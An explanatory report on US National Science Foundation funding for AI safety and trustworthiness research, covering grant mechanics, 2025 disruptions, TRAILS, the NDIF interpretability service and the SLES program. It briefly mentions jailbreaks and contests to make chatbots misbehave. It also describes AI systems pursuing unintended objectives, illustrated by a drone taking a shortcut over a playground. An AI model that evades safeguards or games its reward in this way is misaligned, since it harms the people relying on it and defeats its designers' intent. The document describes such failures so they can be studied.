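# National Science Foundation funding for safe and trustworthy AI, and its disruption in 2025

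## How the National Science Foundation pays for university AI research

The National Science Foundation (NSF) is the US federal agency that funds research and education in science and engineering outside medicine. It is the main federal funder of computer science at universities, and part of that money supports work on making artificial intelligence (AI) reliable, fair and safe. In 2023 and 2024, NSF ran a dedicated AI safety program, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (SLES), with money from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. In 2025, the agency terminated or suspended well over a thousand grants of all kinds, and the White House proposed cutting its budget by more than half. How much damage terminations, suspensions and budget cuts do depends on when NSF pays out grant money and on what terms it may stop a grant.

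Congress created NSF in 1950 as an independent agency. It runs no laboratories. It funds more than 2,000 universities, schools, businesses and other organizations, according to NSF's *Computer and Information Science and Engineering* (2025), a call for computing proposals. *The National Science Foundation (NSF)* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) puts the agency's budget at $9.06 billion in both fiscal year 2024 and fiscal year 2025. (Fiscal year 2025 ran from October 1, 2024 to September 30, 2025.) Congress splits the budget among six accounts. The largest, Research and Related Activities, receives about $7.2 billion. The other five pay for education, large construction projects, running costs, an inspector general and the National Science Board, which governs the agency.

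The research account supports a set of directorates, one for each broad field. The Directorate for Computer and Information Science and Engineering (CISE), which dates from May 1, 1986 (NSF, 2026), covers computing. CISE had $989.4 million in fiscal 2024, about 11 percent of the NSF total. NSF counted roughly $636 million in AI funding across the whole agency that year. The two figures differ because much of CISE's money goes to networks, theory or hardware, and other directorates also fund AI. These sums are small compared with industry's, but NSF provides nearly 80 percent of the funding for fundamental computing research at US institutions, according to the Computing Research Association's *NSF Budget Cuts Would Put the Future of U.S. Innovation and Security*.

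CISE used to consist of divisions, which older documents often mention. After NSF announced a restructuring in December 2025, the directorate replaced its divisions with six thematic areas but kept its programs, according to the University of Florida's *NSF Announces Reorganization* (2026).

### One grant from call to close-out

A grant normally begins with a solicitation, a published call for proposals with its own topic, budget and rules. AI researchers ordinarily apply through the 2025 computing call, Future CoRe. It covers 11 programs, including Robust Intelligence, which funds work on intelligent systems in realistic settings. NSF expected to spend up to $280 million a year on 400 to 600 awards. Researchers may request up to $1 million for a project over at most four years, and a typical project's budget is $150,000 to $250,000 a year.

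A professor who wants to study why image classifiers fail on unfamiliar roads writes a proposal, which her university submits. If it succeeds, the university receives the money and she becomes the grant's principal investigator. She may appear on no more than two Future CoRe proposals in any twelve months, so a rejection uses up one of her two chances. Across all its programs, the NSF funds about 11,000 of 55,000 proposals a year, or one in five.

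An NSF program officer, who is a scientist, engineer or educator, reads the proposal and sends it to outside experts. They judge it on intellectual merit (its potential to advance knowledge) and broader impacts (its potential to benefit society). A proposal used to get three to ten outside reviewers, usually. In December 2025, NSF lowered the minimum to two reviews, one of which may in rare cases come from inside the agency, and made review panels optional, according to COSSA's *National Science Board Releases Anticipated Merit Review Report*. The reviewers only advise the program officer, who makes a recommendation that a more senior official accepts or declines. NSF tries to answer within six months.

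Even approval at that stage doesn't commit any money. Only a grants officer, who works in a separate part of the agency, can do that, after a check of the finances and policy implications. An investigator who hires a student because of an encouraging conversation with her program officer does so at her own risk.

Under NSF's *Grant General Conditions (GC-1)* (2026), the contract terms that come with every ordinary research grant, the university requests payments electronically to meet its current needs, and the government holds the rest. An active grant therefore has both a full value and an unspent balance, and people often quote the full value when they mean the balance. If NSF stops an $800,000 grant after the university has drawn $450,000, the university loses $350,000.

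Most of the money pays for doctoral students, postdocs (researchers on temporary contracts after the doctorate) and some of the professor's time. The other direct costs are travel, publication and equipment, including computers. Grants also cover overhead, which NSF calls indirect costs, for buildings, power and administration. Each university negotiates an overhead rate with the federal government, and that rate applies for the life of the award. At an illustrative rate of 50 percent, overhead adds $65,000 to $130,000 of direct costs, for a total of $195,000. That is typical for one year of a Future CoRe grant, and it might support one or two students and a few weeks of faculty salary. This is too little to train a frontier language model, but enough for theory, small experiments and tests on models built by others.

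In 2025, NSF tried to cap overhead at 15 percent for universities. In the example above, the university would have had to find $45,500 a year elsewhere. A federal court struck down the policy, which NSF (2025) acknowledged in its guidance to grantees, and the 2026 conditions still use negotiated rates.

The investigator files a report every year while the project runs. If a report is late, NSF delays further instalments and any other proposals she has pending. The university may extend the end date once, by up to a year, without new money. Within 120 days after the project ends, the investigator must submit a final annual report and a short report for the general public, which NSF posts unedited.

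### Kinds of award

The programs in Future CoRe are core programs, which open every year and accept proposals on any topic in their field. A safety proposal there competes with proposals on robot grasping or machine translation. SLES was a special solicitation, which reserves money for one topic and sometimes adds review criteria or a partner's contribution. Reserved money helps a young subject a lot because its proposals compete only with one another, but NSF can end that funding simply by not repeating the solicitation.

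NSF has been reducing its number of solicitations. In February, it planned to go from more than 200 to 100 or fewer (NSF, 2026). In September, NSF's acting head promised simpler solicitations, more awards of five years or longer, and quick, small grants for exploratory ideas in *NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science* (Stone, 2026). He also announced prizes and challenges on themes chosen by NSF. Under this plan, narrow subjects will probably have fewer dedicated funds unless NSF picks them as themes.

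Institute awards are much larger and support big teams, often from several universities. Eight quantum research institutes share more than $290 million from NSF, or about $36 million each, while Future CoRe has a $1 million ceiling. NSF usually funds institutes through cooperative agreements, under which its staff stay involved in the work and separate contract terms apply. CISE also runs Expeditions in Computing, for ambitious research agendas too large for a core grant. Expeditions was the directorate's only program among the 12 calls, together worth over $1.5 billion, in NSF's *August 2026 Notices of Funding Opportunity for Foundational Research* (2026).

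The Faculty Early Career Development (CAREER) award funds a single untenured professor for five years to combine research with teaching. For many computer scientists it is the first large grant and the one that establishes their laboratory, so losing it does more harm than the dollar amount suggests. Dolinskaya (2026), the head of CISE, encouraged young researchers to attend a workshop on the program in the spring of 2026.

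Awards in these categories can be standard or continuing grants. NSF commits the full amount of a standard grant at the start, but commits a continuing grant in instalments. Each later instalment depends on satisfactory progress, any special conditions and available funds. A four-year, $800,000 standard grant takes $800,000 from the first year's budget. As a continuing grant in equal annual instalments, it takes $200,000 that year and leaves $600,000 to come from the next three budgets. Continuing grants let NSF start more projects at once but leave those projects exposed to later budget cuts. An agency that switches from continuing to standard grants makes fewer new awards in the year of the switch, even if its budget stays the same.

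### How NSF can stop a grant

*Chapter XII* of NSF's award guide defines suspension as temporarily withholding support until the university corrects a problem or NSF decides to terminate the award. Termination ends all or part of an award before its planned end date.

Most of the grounds for either are typical of a contract: the university breaks the terms, both sides agree to stop, the university asks to stop, or an inquiry finds research misconduct. But NSF's *Grant General Conditions (GC-1)* (2024) also allows the agency to terminate, "to the greatest extent authorized by law", an award that "no longer effectuates the program goals or agency priorities", even if the university is not at fault. This wording comes from a government-wide regulation on federal grants. According to a notice that UMBC, a university in Maryland, passed on to its staff, NSF added the wording to its own termination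 article in a revision that covered new awards, and new money for existing ones, from November 12, 2020. Since few research grants run longer than five years, most of those active in early 2025 would have included the clause.

The clause could mean only that NSF may stop a project that has ceased to serve the purpose for which the agency chose it. It could also mean that new leadership may adopt new priorities and then end grants made under the old ones. The words "no longer" fit both readings. When NSF used the clause for its terminations of April 2025, Coon and Hagen (2025), in *NSF Award Terminations and Statement of Priorities*, told researchers at the University of Minnesota that they were seeing "a significant shift in interpretation and implementation". By July 2026 the NSF conditions omitted the reference to what the law authorizes. Omitting it from a contract cannot give the agency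 a power that Congress has withheld, but it removes an explicit reminder of that limit.

Under the 2026 conditions, a university that accepts a grant also certifies that it runs no diversity programs that violate federal anti-discrimination law. NSF reserves the right to terminate the grant and recover all funds if it does. The condition applies to the whole university, whatever the grant is about.

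Before terminating a grant, NSF normally tells the university what is wrong and gives it a chance to fix the problem, but it may act without notice if it thinks this is reasonable to protect the government's interests. The grant conditions also give the university 30 days to request a review. In 2025, however, NSF refused to consider appeals of terminations based on agency priorities, reasoning that it had alleged no deficiency for the university to dispute. Universities that lost grants for this reason could contest the decision only in court, although a university accused of mismanaging a grant could still appeal within NSF.

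When NSF terminates a grant, it pays allowable costs up to the effective date and, after that, only costs the university could not reasonably avoid. The university has 30 days to send a summary of progress and an itemized account. In 2025 NSF waived all other reports on terminated grants, including the public report, which makes it harder to find out what the unfinished projects achieved.

### Request, appropriation, spending

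This funding is decided in three steps each year. First, the President sends Congress a budget request. It is supposed to arrive in February but often comes later; NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) is dated April 3. House and Senate committees then write their own bills, and the two chambers must agree on one, which becomes law as the appropriation once it is signed. If the appropriation is not ready by October 1, Congress can pass a stopgap law, usually at the previous year's level. Finally, NSF divides the money among its directorates and programs and commits it to grants.

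A budget request doesn't bind Congress, but it can still do harm before Congress acts. Program officers who may have half as much money next year have good reason to hold back on new grants.

Congress can pass NSF's appropriation late, and NSF may not receive money even after it is appropriated. Both happened in fiscal 2025. The full-year law was enacted on March 15, 2025, five and a half months into the fiscal year, and kept NSF at its 2024 funding level. It included $234 million for large construction projects, which Congress had labelled emergency spending. According to the Congressional Research Service, the President decided that there was no emergency and canceled that money.

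The last step gets the least attention, but it may matter most for a small field. Congress generally appropriates by account. The committee bills for fiscal 2026 gave a single figure for NSF research and none for CISE or AI safety. A particular program can therefore disappear without a vote in Congress, even if Congress funds NSF in full. Instalments on old continuing grants also come out of the same money as new awards. NSF also needs staff to spend its money. Cobb (2026) reported in *NSB Receives Update on NSF Restructuring and Changes to Merit Review* that NSF's staff in February 2026 was 65 percent of its size a year earlier, mostly because people had accepted an offer to resign.

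### "Safe" and "trustworthy" AI

NSF uses "trustworthy AI" as a broad label covering robustness (the system keeps working when conditions change), interpretability (people can find out why it produced a given output), fairness, privacy, accountability and safety. "Safe AI" is narrower. In SLES, it meant research on whether a system containing machine learning will avoid causing harm when it operates. NSF's Directorate for Computer and Information Science and Engineering (CISE) still uses both words. One of its thematic areas funds technologies that "operate safely and reliably", and its description of cybersecurity research lists "trustworthiness" alongside security and privacy.

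Two invented projects illustrate the difference between safe AI and trustworthy AI. In the first, a team trains a controller for a delivery drone, proves that the drone will stay two meters away from people in winds up to a stated speed, and adds a monitor that switches to a simple backup when the wind is stronger. This is safe AI and therefore also trustworthy AI. In the second, a team measures whether a loan-scoring model turns down qualified applicants from one group more often than from another, and corrects the disparity. This is only trustworthy AI, because the harm is unjust treatment and the researchers make no claim about dangerous behavior.

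Many projects fall in between. The professor with the image classifiers is studying robustness, and whether she is also studying safety depends largely on whether she connects the classifiers' errors to what a car would do next. Any total for NSF's spending on AI safety therefore depends on whether the person counting includes projects like hers.

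## Grants and institutes for trustworthy AI up to 2024

In 2019, NSF began to reserve money for one part of trustworthy AI, the fairness of automated decisions. It ran the Program on Fairness in Artificial Intelligence with Amazon and made grants in three rounds, from 2020 to 2022.

In the first call for proposals, NSF (2019) offered $7.6 million for six to nine projects, each worth $750,000 to $1.25 million and lasting up to three years. Its reasoning was partly economic, arguing that people will accept AI on a large scale only if they trust it, and that trust depends on showing that a system is fair, transparent, explainable and accountable. The program funded computer science rather than social criticism. The lead researcher had to have expertise in computing, and each team had to explain how it would build its ideas into a real system and evaluate them.

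In its last call, NSF (2021) was more open about how hard the subject is. Computer scientists had mostly worked with statistical measures of fairness, and different measures can give different verdicts on the same system. Suppose that 60 of 100 loan applicants in one group would repay, and 40 of 100 in another. A model that predicts repayment perfectly would approve 60 and 40, so it would fail statistical parity, which requires equal approval rates. Approving 50 in each group would meet that requirement, but the lender would then reject ten people in the first group who would have repaid and lend to ten in the second who would not. NSF believed that choosing between such measures goes beyond technology and needs input from policy makers, managers and the justice system.

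NSF (2021) announced 11 projects in the second round of grants. One recruited crowds of ordinary users to look for bias in AI systems, and another studied the cases in which a medical model becomes less accurate for some groups when it is given a patient's age or weight. According to NSF (2022), the third round provided up to $9.5 million for 13 projects, or up to about $730,000 each on average. These projects included speech recognition for a broader range of speakers and an interpretable system for the care of critically ill patients.

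Amazon paid about half of the funding. Henry Kautz, who then headed the NSF division in charge, said each partner was contributing roughly $10 million over three years, according to Nextgov's *How NSF and Amazon Are Collectively Tackling Artificial Intelligence-Based Bias* (2021). As a company that sells AI, Amazon has an interest in which kinds of unfairness researchers look for, and NSF gave it no part in choosing the projects. Amazon's employees could join a team only if their main job was elsewhere. NSF hoped to gain access to the company's knowledge of how industry builds and uses AI, according to its *Supporting the Foundation of Fairness in AI*. NSF again combined outside money with its own review process in its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (SLES) program.

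### Looking for the rest of the money

Fairness had its own program, but most other work on trustworthy AI did not. NSF told applicants whose main idea concerned differential privacy to apply to Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace, its program for security and privacy research. (Differential privacy adds a measured amount of random noise to a calculation, so the result reveals almost nothing about any one person in the data.) A new method for keeping a vision system accurate in fog would more naturally go to the core program Robust Intelligence, which funds much besides robustness despite its name. Neither program's budget therefore shows how much NSF spent on making AI trustworthy, and finding out requires reading the individual grants.

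In *Trust Issues*, the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organization, classified a sample of NSF computing grants from fiscal years 2018 to 2022. Its analysts searched NSF's public award database for grants from the computing directorate, CISE, that contained terms such as "machine learning", "computer vision" and "AI". The search returned about 1,000 grants a year. They drew 100 at random from each year, read the 500 titles and abstracts, and sorted the grants by hand according to each project's main aim. Four categories counted as trustworthy AI: robustness and safety, interpretability, fairness, and privacy. The others were for work that makes AI more capable, work that applies existing AI to another field, and grants that turned out not to be about AI. Where a project had several aims, the analysts also recorded a second or third.

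The analysts estimated that about 10 to 15 percent of CISE's AI funding each year went to projects whose main aim was trustworthy AI. Including projects with trustworthiness as a lesser aim raised the five-year figure to about 18 percent. Robustness received about 6 percent a year, and interpretability and fairness about 2 percent each. Privacy's share grew from 0.1 percent to about 5 percent according to the summary, or from under 1 percent to over 6 percent according to the detailed findings. Most of this growth came around fiscal 2020, and the analysts could not explain it.

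The analysts warned that these numbers are rough. If six of 100 AI grants in a sample concern robustness, the true share could be from 3 to 12 percent. The actual uncertainty is larger, because the analysts discarded the sampled grants that weren't about AI, and because one big award can change the share of money much more than the share of projects. A finding of 2 percent may rest on one or two grants a year. If the other three areas had held steady, the growth in privacy would have raised the total by about half, yet the analysts saw no trend in the total, possibly because of random variation from year to year. The low overall share is more credible than any of the yearly changes.

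The keyword search also introduces errors. It can miss a project on "neural networks" or "autonomous vehicles" whose record contains none of the listed terms. It also picks up grants that mention machine learning only in passing, so the analysts sorted the results by hand. Sorting by keyword would have been worse, because "robust" and "trustworthy" are common in abstracts of every kind, while an abstract about proving that a controller never leaves a safe region may use neither word. Sorting by hand is still limited, because abstracts describe only the aims that researchers chose to advertise. The database also understates spending on fairness, since it lists only NSF's share of the grants that Amazon co-funded, according to NSF's *Notice for Fairness in Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Amazon*.

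For AI safety, the biggest limitation is that the analysts put robustness and safety in one category. The 6 percent includes any work on reliability under unfamiliar conditions, whether a failure would mislabel a photograph or crash a car, so safety in the narrower sense must have received less.

The Federation of American Scientists compared the roughly $20 million a year in programs devoted to trustworthiness, including SLES, with nearly $800 million a year for AI research across NSF. It recommended adding programs on specific trustworthiness problems until such programs made up a significant fraction of the AI budget. It also recommended that every AI proposal explain what it would contribute to trustworthiness, perhaps as part of its broader impacts, and that reviewers favor proposals that would contribute more. It suggested that NSF invite proposals through an open letter to researchers,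 and encourage or require grantees to follow the risk management framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It asked for particular attention to large general-purpose models such as GPT-4, because companies may have too little incentive to do much of this research and academics can do it usefully.

### TRAILS

NSF's largest single award for trustworthy AI in this period was $20 million for the Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law & Society (TRAILS), roughly as much as the entire Fairness in AI program, including Amazon's half. TRAILS was one of seven new National AI Research Institutes, worth $140 million in total, that NSF announced on May 4, 2023. Together with two earlier rounds, they brought spending on the institutes, which NSF funds with other agencies and companies, to close to half a billion dollars. Most of the new institutes focused on subjects such as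 farming, education or the brain, while TRAILS was devoted entirely to trustworthiness.

The University of Maryland leads TRAILS with George Washington University, Morgan State University and Cornell University, and NIST contributes money and expertise in measurement. In *UMD Leads New $20M NSF Institute for Trustworthy AI* (University of Maryland, 2023), the institute's director, Hal Daumé III, described two opposite errors. People "overtrust" AI when they rely on it for things it cannot do, and may hand power to systems that do not act in their interest. They "undertrust" it when they avoid a system that would help them. The aim is for people to trust a system as much as it deserves, so improving the system is not enough.

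The research has four parts. One involves people in the design of AI systems that will affect them. Another develops algorithms, including tools that make systems more robust and easier to understand. In the third, psychologists and engineers study how people interpret the output of AI systems. In the fourth, policy researchers study how governments and the public can oversee the technology.

TRAILS also makes small grants to start new projects at its member universities. In July 2025 it gave just over $750,000 to seven teams (TRAILS, 2025). One team was building open-source software that lets outsiders audit a language model for properties that matter to a particular group of users. Another planned contests in which members of the public try to make chatbots misbehave, partly to see whether taking part changes how much they trust the technology. A third was comparing how more mature fields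 divide responsibility for safety among organizations, to find lessons for AI. Other teams were studying copyright trials and the decision to evacuate during the 2025 Los Angeles wildfires.

The next round, in August 2026, was smaller, with just over $515,000 for five projects, according to TRAILS. One project aims to make drones that use vision-language models safer in cities by helping them make decisions faster and testing them in simulation against changing light and sudden obstacles. The other four concern public health training, how people express trust in ordinary language, AI policy in local government, and how to rebuild trust after an AI system fails.

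The institute survived 2025 and was still starting projects more than a year later. Its position was fairly secure because NSF had already committed most of its funding. HigherGov's *Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law and Society (TRAILS)*, a copy of the federal award record, shows that NSF committed $2.25 million at the start and had committed about $17.2 million in total by September 2025, with the award due to run until May 2028. Less than $3 million of the announced $20 million had yet to be committed.

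In 2023 the institute said it wanted to move AI from a practice driven by technical innovation to one driven by ethics, human rights and the views of marginalized communities. By July 2025 its stated goal was to encourage "tech innovation and competitiveness" through science focused on human rights and human flourishing. Its four research areas stayed largely the same, so the new wording looks more like an adjustment to a new administration than a new research program.

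### The National Deep Inference Fabric

In May 2024, NSF awarded Northeastern University $9 million over four years for the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a shared service for studying the insides of large AI models. Inference is the process of turning an input into an output with a trained model. Commercial chatbots let researchers see only the input and output. To find out why a model gave an answer, researchers need its activations, the numbers it computes in between, and ideally a way to change them and see how the output changes.

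Some companies publish their models' parameters, the numbers fixed in training, so anyone may study these open-weight models. But the largest are hard to run. A model with 530 billion parameters needs about a terabyte of memory on specialized processors, spread over several machines. In *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) surveyed 184 interpretability papers to see how much this mattered. Of those published since February 2023, 60.6 percent still studied models that scored below 40 percent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test on which guessing earns 25 percent, although much more capable open models were available by then. Researchers may have good scientific reasons to start with a small model, so the survey doesn't prove that cost was the obstacle, but cost and engineering are probably a large part of the reason.

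NDIF loads a large model once and lets many researchers experiment on it from their own computers. In one example from Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B, a model with eight billion parameters, receives the unfinished sentence "The truth is the". The experiment sets three neurons, individual units inside the model, to a high value. The model then produces a word with the opposite meaning, such as "lie", instead of "truth".

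1. The researcher writes a few lines of Python using NNsight, NDIF's free software library. NNsight downloads an outline of the model without its parameters. If the model's developer restricts access, she needs the developer's permission to get the outline, and cannot go further without it.
2. In her code she names the layer and the three neurons, sets them to 10, and marks the model's output for saving. NNsight doesn't carry out these instructions yet. It records them as an intervention graph, a map of which internal values the experiment reads and which it replaces. It can also check at this stage that the arrays of numbers have compatible sizes.
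3. A single setting, `remote=True`, makes NNsight convert the graph to text and send it to NDIF.
4. NDIF passes the graph to the machines that already hold the model. A very large model occupies several machines, each with a slice of the parameters, and every machine receives the whole graph.
5. The model processes the sentence layer by layer. At the chosen layer, NDIF replaces the three values with 10, and the remaining layers continue from the altered numbers.
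6. NDIF collects the output that she marked and notifies her computer, which downloads it. She can now compare the altered answer with the model's ordinary one.

An intervention graph describes an experiment on a model's computation, which is represented as a network of values and operations with arrows showing which feeds into which. The experiment adds its own operations and connects them to the model with arrows called getters and setters. Getters carry a value *v* out of the model, and setters carry a new value back into one of the model's operations, *a*. The combined network must contain no loops, so no path may lead from *a* forward to *v*. Otherwise, the experiment would depend on a value that the model can compute only after the experiment has changed it. Within a single pass, a researcher can therefore use an early layer to alter a later one, but not the reverse.

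Users can share one copy of the model because each sends a description of an experiment instead of being given a machine. One user's changes affect only that user's request. Anthropic had earlier built an internal system called Garçon for inspecting large models remotely, but it ran whatever code a researcher wrote, so each user needed a separate copy of the model.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed NDIF on activation patching, a standard method in which researchers copy activations from one run of a model into another to see which of them cause a behavior. They used models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. On a conventional research computer, loading time grew almost in proportion to model size. On NDIF it was negligible because the model was already running. Network communication added a roughly constant delay, which made NDIF slower for the smallest models but faster from about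 three billion parameters upward. On experiments that change activations, NDIF was also much faster than Petals, an earlier system that spreads a model over volunteers' computers. Petals has to send the activations to the researcher and back, while NDIF changes them in place.

The service was open by spring 2026. NDIF's *The Fabric* offers free access to researchers and teachers with a US affiliation or a US collaborator, on processors at the University of Illinois that belong to NSF's computing network. People who don't write code can use a browser tool called Workbench. NDIF counted 32 papers that had used its software or computers, though some of those researchers may have run NNsight only on their own machines. *NAIRR at 2 years*, NSF's 2026 article about its national AI computing program, still described NDIF as something researchers "will be able" to use.

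HigherGov's *National Deep Inference Fabric for Very Large Language Models* lists the award as active, with about $6.2 million committed by August 2025 and an end date of April 2028. The full award averages $2.25 million a year. If interpretability received 2 percent of an AI budget of at most $800 million, as the earlier estimates suggest, it received no more than $16 million a year, so NDIF was a substantial addition to a small field.

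Because the software is free, other groups can build their own version. *eDIF* (Heithoff, Kalogiannis and colleagues, 2025) describes one built at a university in Ansbach, Germany, with eight processors and a largest model of about 70 billion parameters. In a six-week pilot, 16 researchers from seven European countries used it, and traffic peaked at more than 700 requests in a day. Users rated its ease of use 4.2 out of 5. The service stayed up throughout, but models that ran across several processors sometimes crashed, and downloading large sets of activations was slow. The pilot shows that a master's program can set up such a service with modest equipment, but not that Europe could replace the Illinois machines, which can host models several times larger.

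NDIF's main limitation is that it cannot give researchers access to the internals of closed models. Its designers say companies could offer the same kind of access without giving away their parameters, but NDIF depends on what developers choose to publish. The largest example in NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* is Llama-3.1-405B, which Meta released in 2024. NDIF has brought academics much closer to the leading models than before, but the systems they study are still not the ones most people use.

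NDIF has had support from both sides of the debate over the purpose of AI research. In its announcement, NSF linked the project to the Biden administration's executive order on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker behind SLES, supported six of the people who wrote the NDIF paper. In March 2025, while a new administration was drafting its AI plan, NDIF's director David Bau and three colleagues presented interpretability as a matter of national strength, arguing in *AI Dominance Requires Interpretability and Standards for Transparency and Security* (Bau, McGrath and colleagues, 2025) that the country that understands AI will dominate it. Interpretability research is easy to defend on grounds of either safety or national strength, but research on fairness and public participation has been harder to defend.

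### Does fairness research count as safety research?

People who work on AI disagree about whether projects like those at TRAILS count as safety research. One argument for including them is that a model that wrongly denies someone medical care injures that person, whatever the technical cause, and that this is already happening. NIST's definition of trustworthy AI also lists the management of harmful bias alongside safety and security. The technical problems overlap too. In 2021 NSF invited fairness proposals for algorithms that adjust when training and test data differ because of differences between population groups. This is a case of distribution shift, a difference between the data developers used to train or test a system and the data it receives in use. Distribution shift is also a central problem in safety research, and a method that detects it for one purpose may well work for the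 other.

A separate argument for participation is that engineers can prove a system obeys a rule, but somebody must choose the rule, and the people at risk may know about dangers the engineers have missed. Daumé's worry about people ceding power to systems that do not serve them is also close to what many safety researchers mean by losing control of AI.

The opposing view comes mostly from people who worry about catastrophes, including human extinction. They argue that a system can treat every group equally and still deceive its operators or help someone build a weapon, and that asking communities what they want AI to do gives no way to check whether a very capable model does it. To these critics, TRAILS looked like a social justice project with little bearing on the dangers that concern them most. They also object that a funder that reports all trustworthy AI work as safety can appear to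 spend heavily on catastrophic risk while spending almost nothing on it.

Advocates of fairness research often justify it on grounds other than preventing catastrophe. NSF cited public acceptance and shared benefits in its calls, and the Federation of American Scientists' *A Policy Agenda for Fostering Trust and Fairness in AI* (2026) pairs fairness with public trust in areas such as health care and government benefits. Those are sufficient reasons to fund the work.

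The critics are right that the two categories should be counted separately, but sorting by program is too crude. Of the 12 projects that TRAILS started in 2025 and 2026, four have a fairly direct connection to safety: the auditing software, the public contests to make chatbots misbehave, the comparison with safety oversight in other fields, and the drone project. The copyright study has none. Counting all of TRAILS would overstate NSF's spending on safety, while excluding it would omit those four projects.

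## The Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program: origin, rules and awards

Safety is one of several concerns at TRAILS, but in February 2023 NSF opened a program devoted entirely to it, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (SLES). Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving) provided part of the money. For at least a year before that, some people in AI safety had wanted NSF to take up the subject. Others in the field thought NSF's involvement would do harm.

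### The campaign of 2022

In January 2022, NSF was asking the public to suggest topics for the 2023 round of its Convergence Accelerator, which funds a few themes at a time. Shiri Dori-Hacohen, a researcher with a grant from an earlier round, urged members of an AI safety mailing list to send in distinct but related proposals by the end of February. She wrote that coordinated responses had led NSF to choose disinformation as a topic for 2021, which brought in $9 million of grants. *Action*, a post on the effective altruism movement's online forum, spread her appeal and asked for volunteers.

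Several readers objected. One argued that at least four private funders already had more money for AI safety than good applicants, and that NSF would take over six months to judge a proposal. This commenter also warned that NSF's reviewers might have impressive qualifications but little understanding of the problem, so the grants would go to academics in neighboring fields who had learned to describe their existing work as safety. Another commenter, Habryka, reported that everyone he knew in the field who had accepted government money seemed to regret it. Supporters replied that NSF money would bring prestige and new researchers, and that the surplus of private money might not last. One suggested proposing a topic too specific to be diluted, such as mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what the parts of a neural network do.

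Habryka expected the surplus to last for years, but one of the largest funders, the FTX Future Fund, was gone by November. It had given AI safety projects an estimated $32 million between February and August 2022 and closed when the cryptocurrency exchange behind it went bankrupt, according to *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*.

SLES came about separately, through NSF's computing directorate. *$20 Million in NSF Grants for Safety Research*, the LessWrong forum post announcing the program, credits "a year of negotiation" and calls Open Philanthropy's support essential. The negotiation must therefore have begun around the time of the campaign, but there is no evidence that one influenced the other.

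### Who paid

Open Philanthropy gave NSF $5 million to pass on to research projects in April 2023, two months after the call for proposals came out. The gift was about three times the size of Open Philanthropy's average AI safety grant.

The call also names Good Ventures as a partner, but this need not mean a second contribution, because Good Ventures pays for grants that Open Philanthropy recommends. It is the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The only private payment on record is the $5 million, and *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* gives the same figure. Private money therefore made up a quarter of the planned $20 million, and NSF supplied the other $15 million. Private partners usually pay a larger share. Amazon paid half of the fairness program, and in NSF's *National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research Institutes* the agency and the Simons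 Foundation planned to split the cost of up to two institutes evenly.

### What applicants had to show

NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* solicitation of February 27, 2023, offered $10 million in each of fiscal years 2023 and 2024. Foundation projects could receive up to $800,000 over up to three years, and Synergy projects up to $1.5 million over up to four. NSF planned to fund at most five Foundation and four Synergy projects after each of two deadlines, in May 2023 and January 2024. Nine such awards at the maximum amounts would total exactly $10 million. NSF planned to make standard grants, so later budget cuts would not affect them, although terminations could.

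A learning-enabled system is any system that includes machine learning. Developers usually test such a system on a fixed set of examples, which reveals little about conditions the examples leave out. Proving that it is safe for every possible input may be impossible. NSF wanted a middle ground, with guarantees that hold for data generated systematically from realistic but pessimistic assumptions about the environment, and monitoring during use for conditions those assumptions missed.

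Each proposal needed four sections with fixed headings. If any was missing, NSF returned the proposal without review. For the delivery drone that must stay two meters away from people, the team would use "Components" to describe the drone's learned parts, perhaps a network that spots people in camera images and a controller that steers, and explain why they suit the task. "Rationale" would explain in plain language what safety means for the drone as a whole and why it matters. The "Safety Plan" would contain the assumptions, such as a maximum wind speed, and the tools for measuring how well the drone meets the requirement. "Validation" would cover simulations and prototypes. Synergy teams also had to experiment on an actual system, which could be scaled down.

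The guarantee had to cover the system from end to end. A team might show that its network detects 99.9 percent of pedestrians and still not know whether the drone keeps a safe distance from them, because the controller could react too late.

NSF ran the review and chose the winners. Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, the donors, had no vote, but they could observe the review, read the proposals and unsigned reviews, and receive the projects' annual and final reports. The donors' employees could not take part in a proposal, even as unpaid collaborators or by writing a letter of support. This rule was stricter than the one for Amazon's employees in the fairness program.

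### What NSF ruled out and let in

NSF excluded projects that would make a system safer mainly as a side effect of better ordinary performance, such as higher accuracy on standard tasks. For example, a better pedestrian detector would make a drone safer, but companies already have plenty of reasons to build one. The LessWrong announcement interpreted this rule as excluding research that would significantly speed up AI in general. A commenter objected that the rule excludes less than that, since a project that found a new way to see how models work could qualify even if it helped developers build stronger AI more than it helped safety. The commenter's reading fits the text better, because the rule concerns how a project improves safety, not whether it also makes AI more powerful.

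NSF also excluded research on defending systems against adversaries, including defenses against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a chatbot to ignore its safeguards. It gave no reason, though its Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace program already funded security research. Researchers could still attack systems themselves to find weak points. Nikolai Matni of the University of Pennsylvania (Penn), for example, considered training robots against the worst conditions they could be expected to meet (Mallon, 2023, *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants*). The exclusion looked dated by February 2025, when SLES investigators met colleagues from other parts of AI at Penn and one of their four working groups dealt with attacks and defenses (*Science of Safe AI*, 2025, the report of the meeting).

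The topics NSF included were more unusual for a federal program. It invited interpretability research as a way to find misbehavior that outside testing would miss. It also counted silent failures as unsafe, including "competently achieving unintended objectives". Suppose the drone's designers reward it for fast deliveries, and it learns to take a shortcut low over a playground. It flies well, but pursues an objective its designers did not want. People who worry about catastrophes from AI regard this as close to the central problem, because a more capable system will pursue the wrong objective more effectively. NSF described the problem in terms that a control engineer with no interest in superintelligence could accept.

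### The first round

On October 31, 2023, NSF (2023) announced grants totaling $10.9 million for 11 projects, two more than it had planned, with an average of about $990,000 each. The table is based on NSF's published project summaries. Reinforcement learning, which appears twice, trains a system by trial and error with rewards.

| Universities | Subject |
|---|---|
| Wisconsin–Madison | Detecting data unlike what a model normally sees |
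| Princeton | A supervisor that monitors robots and intervenes |
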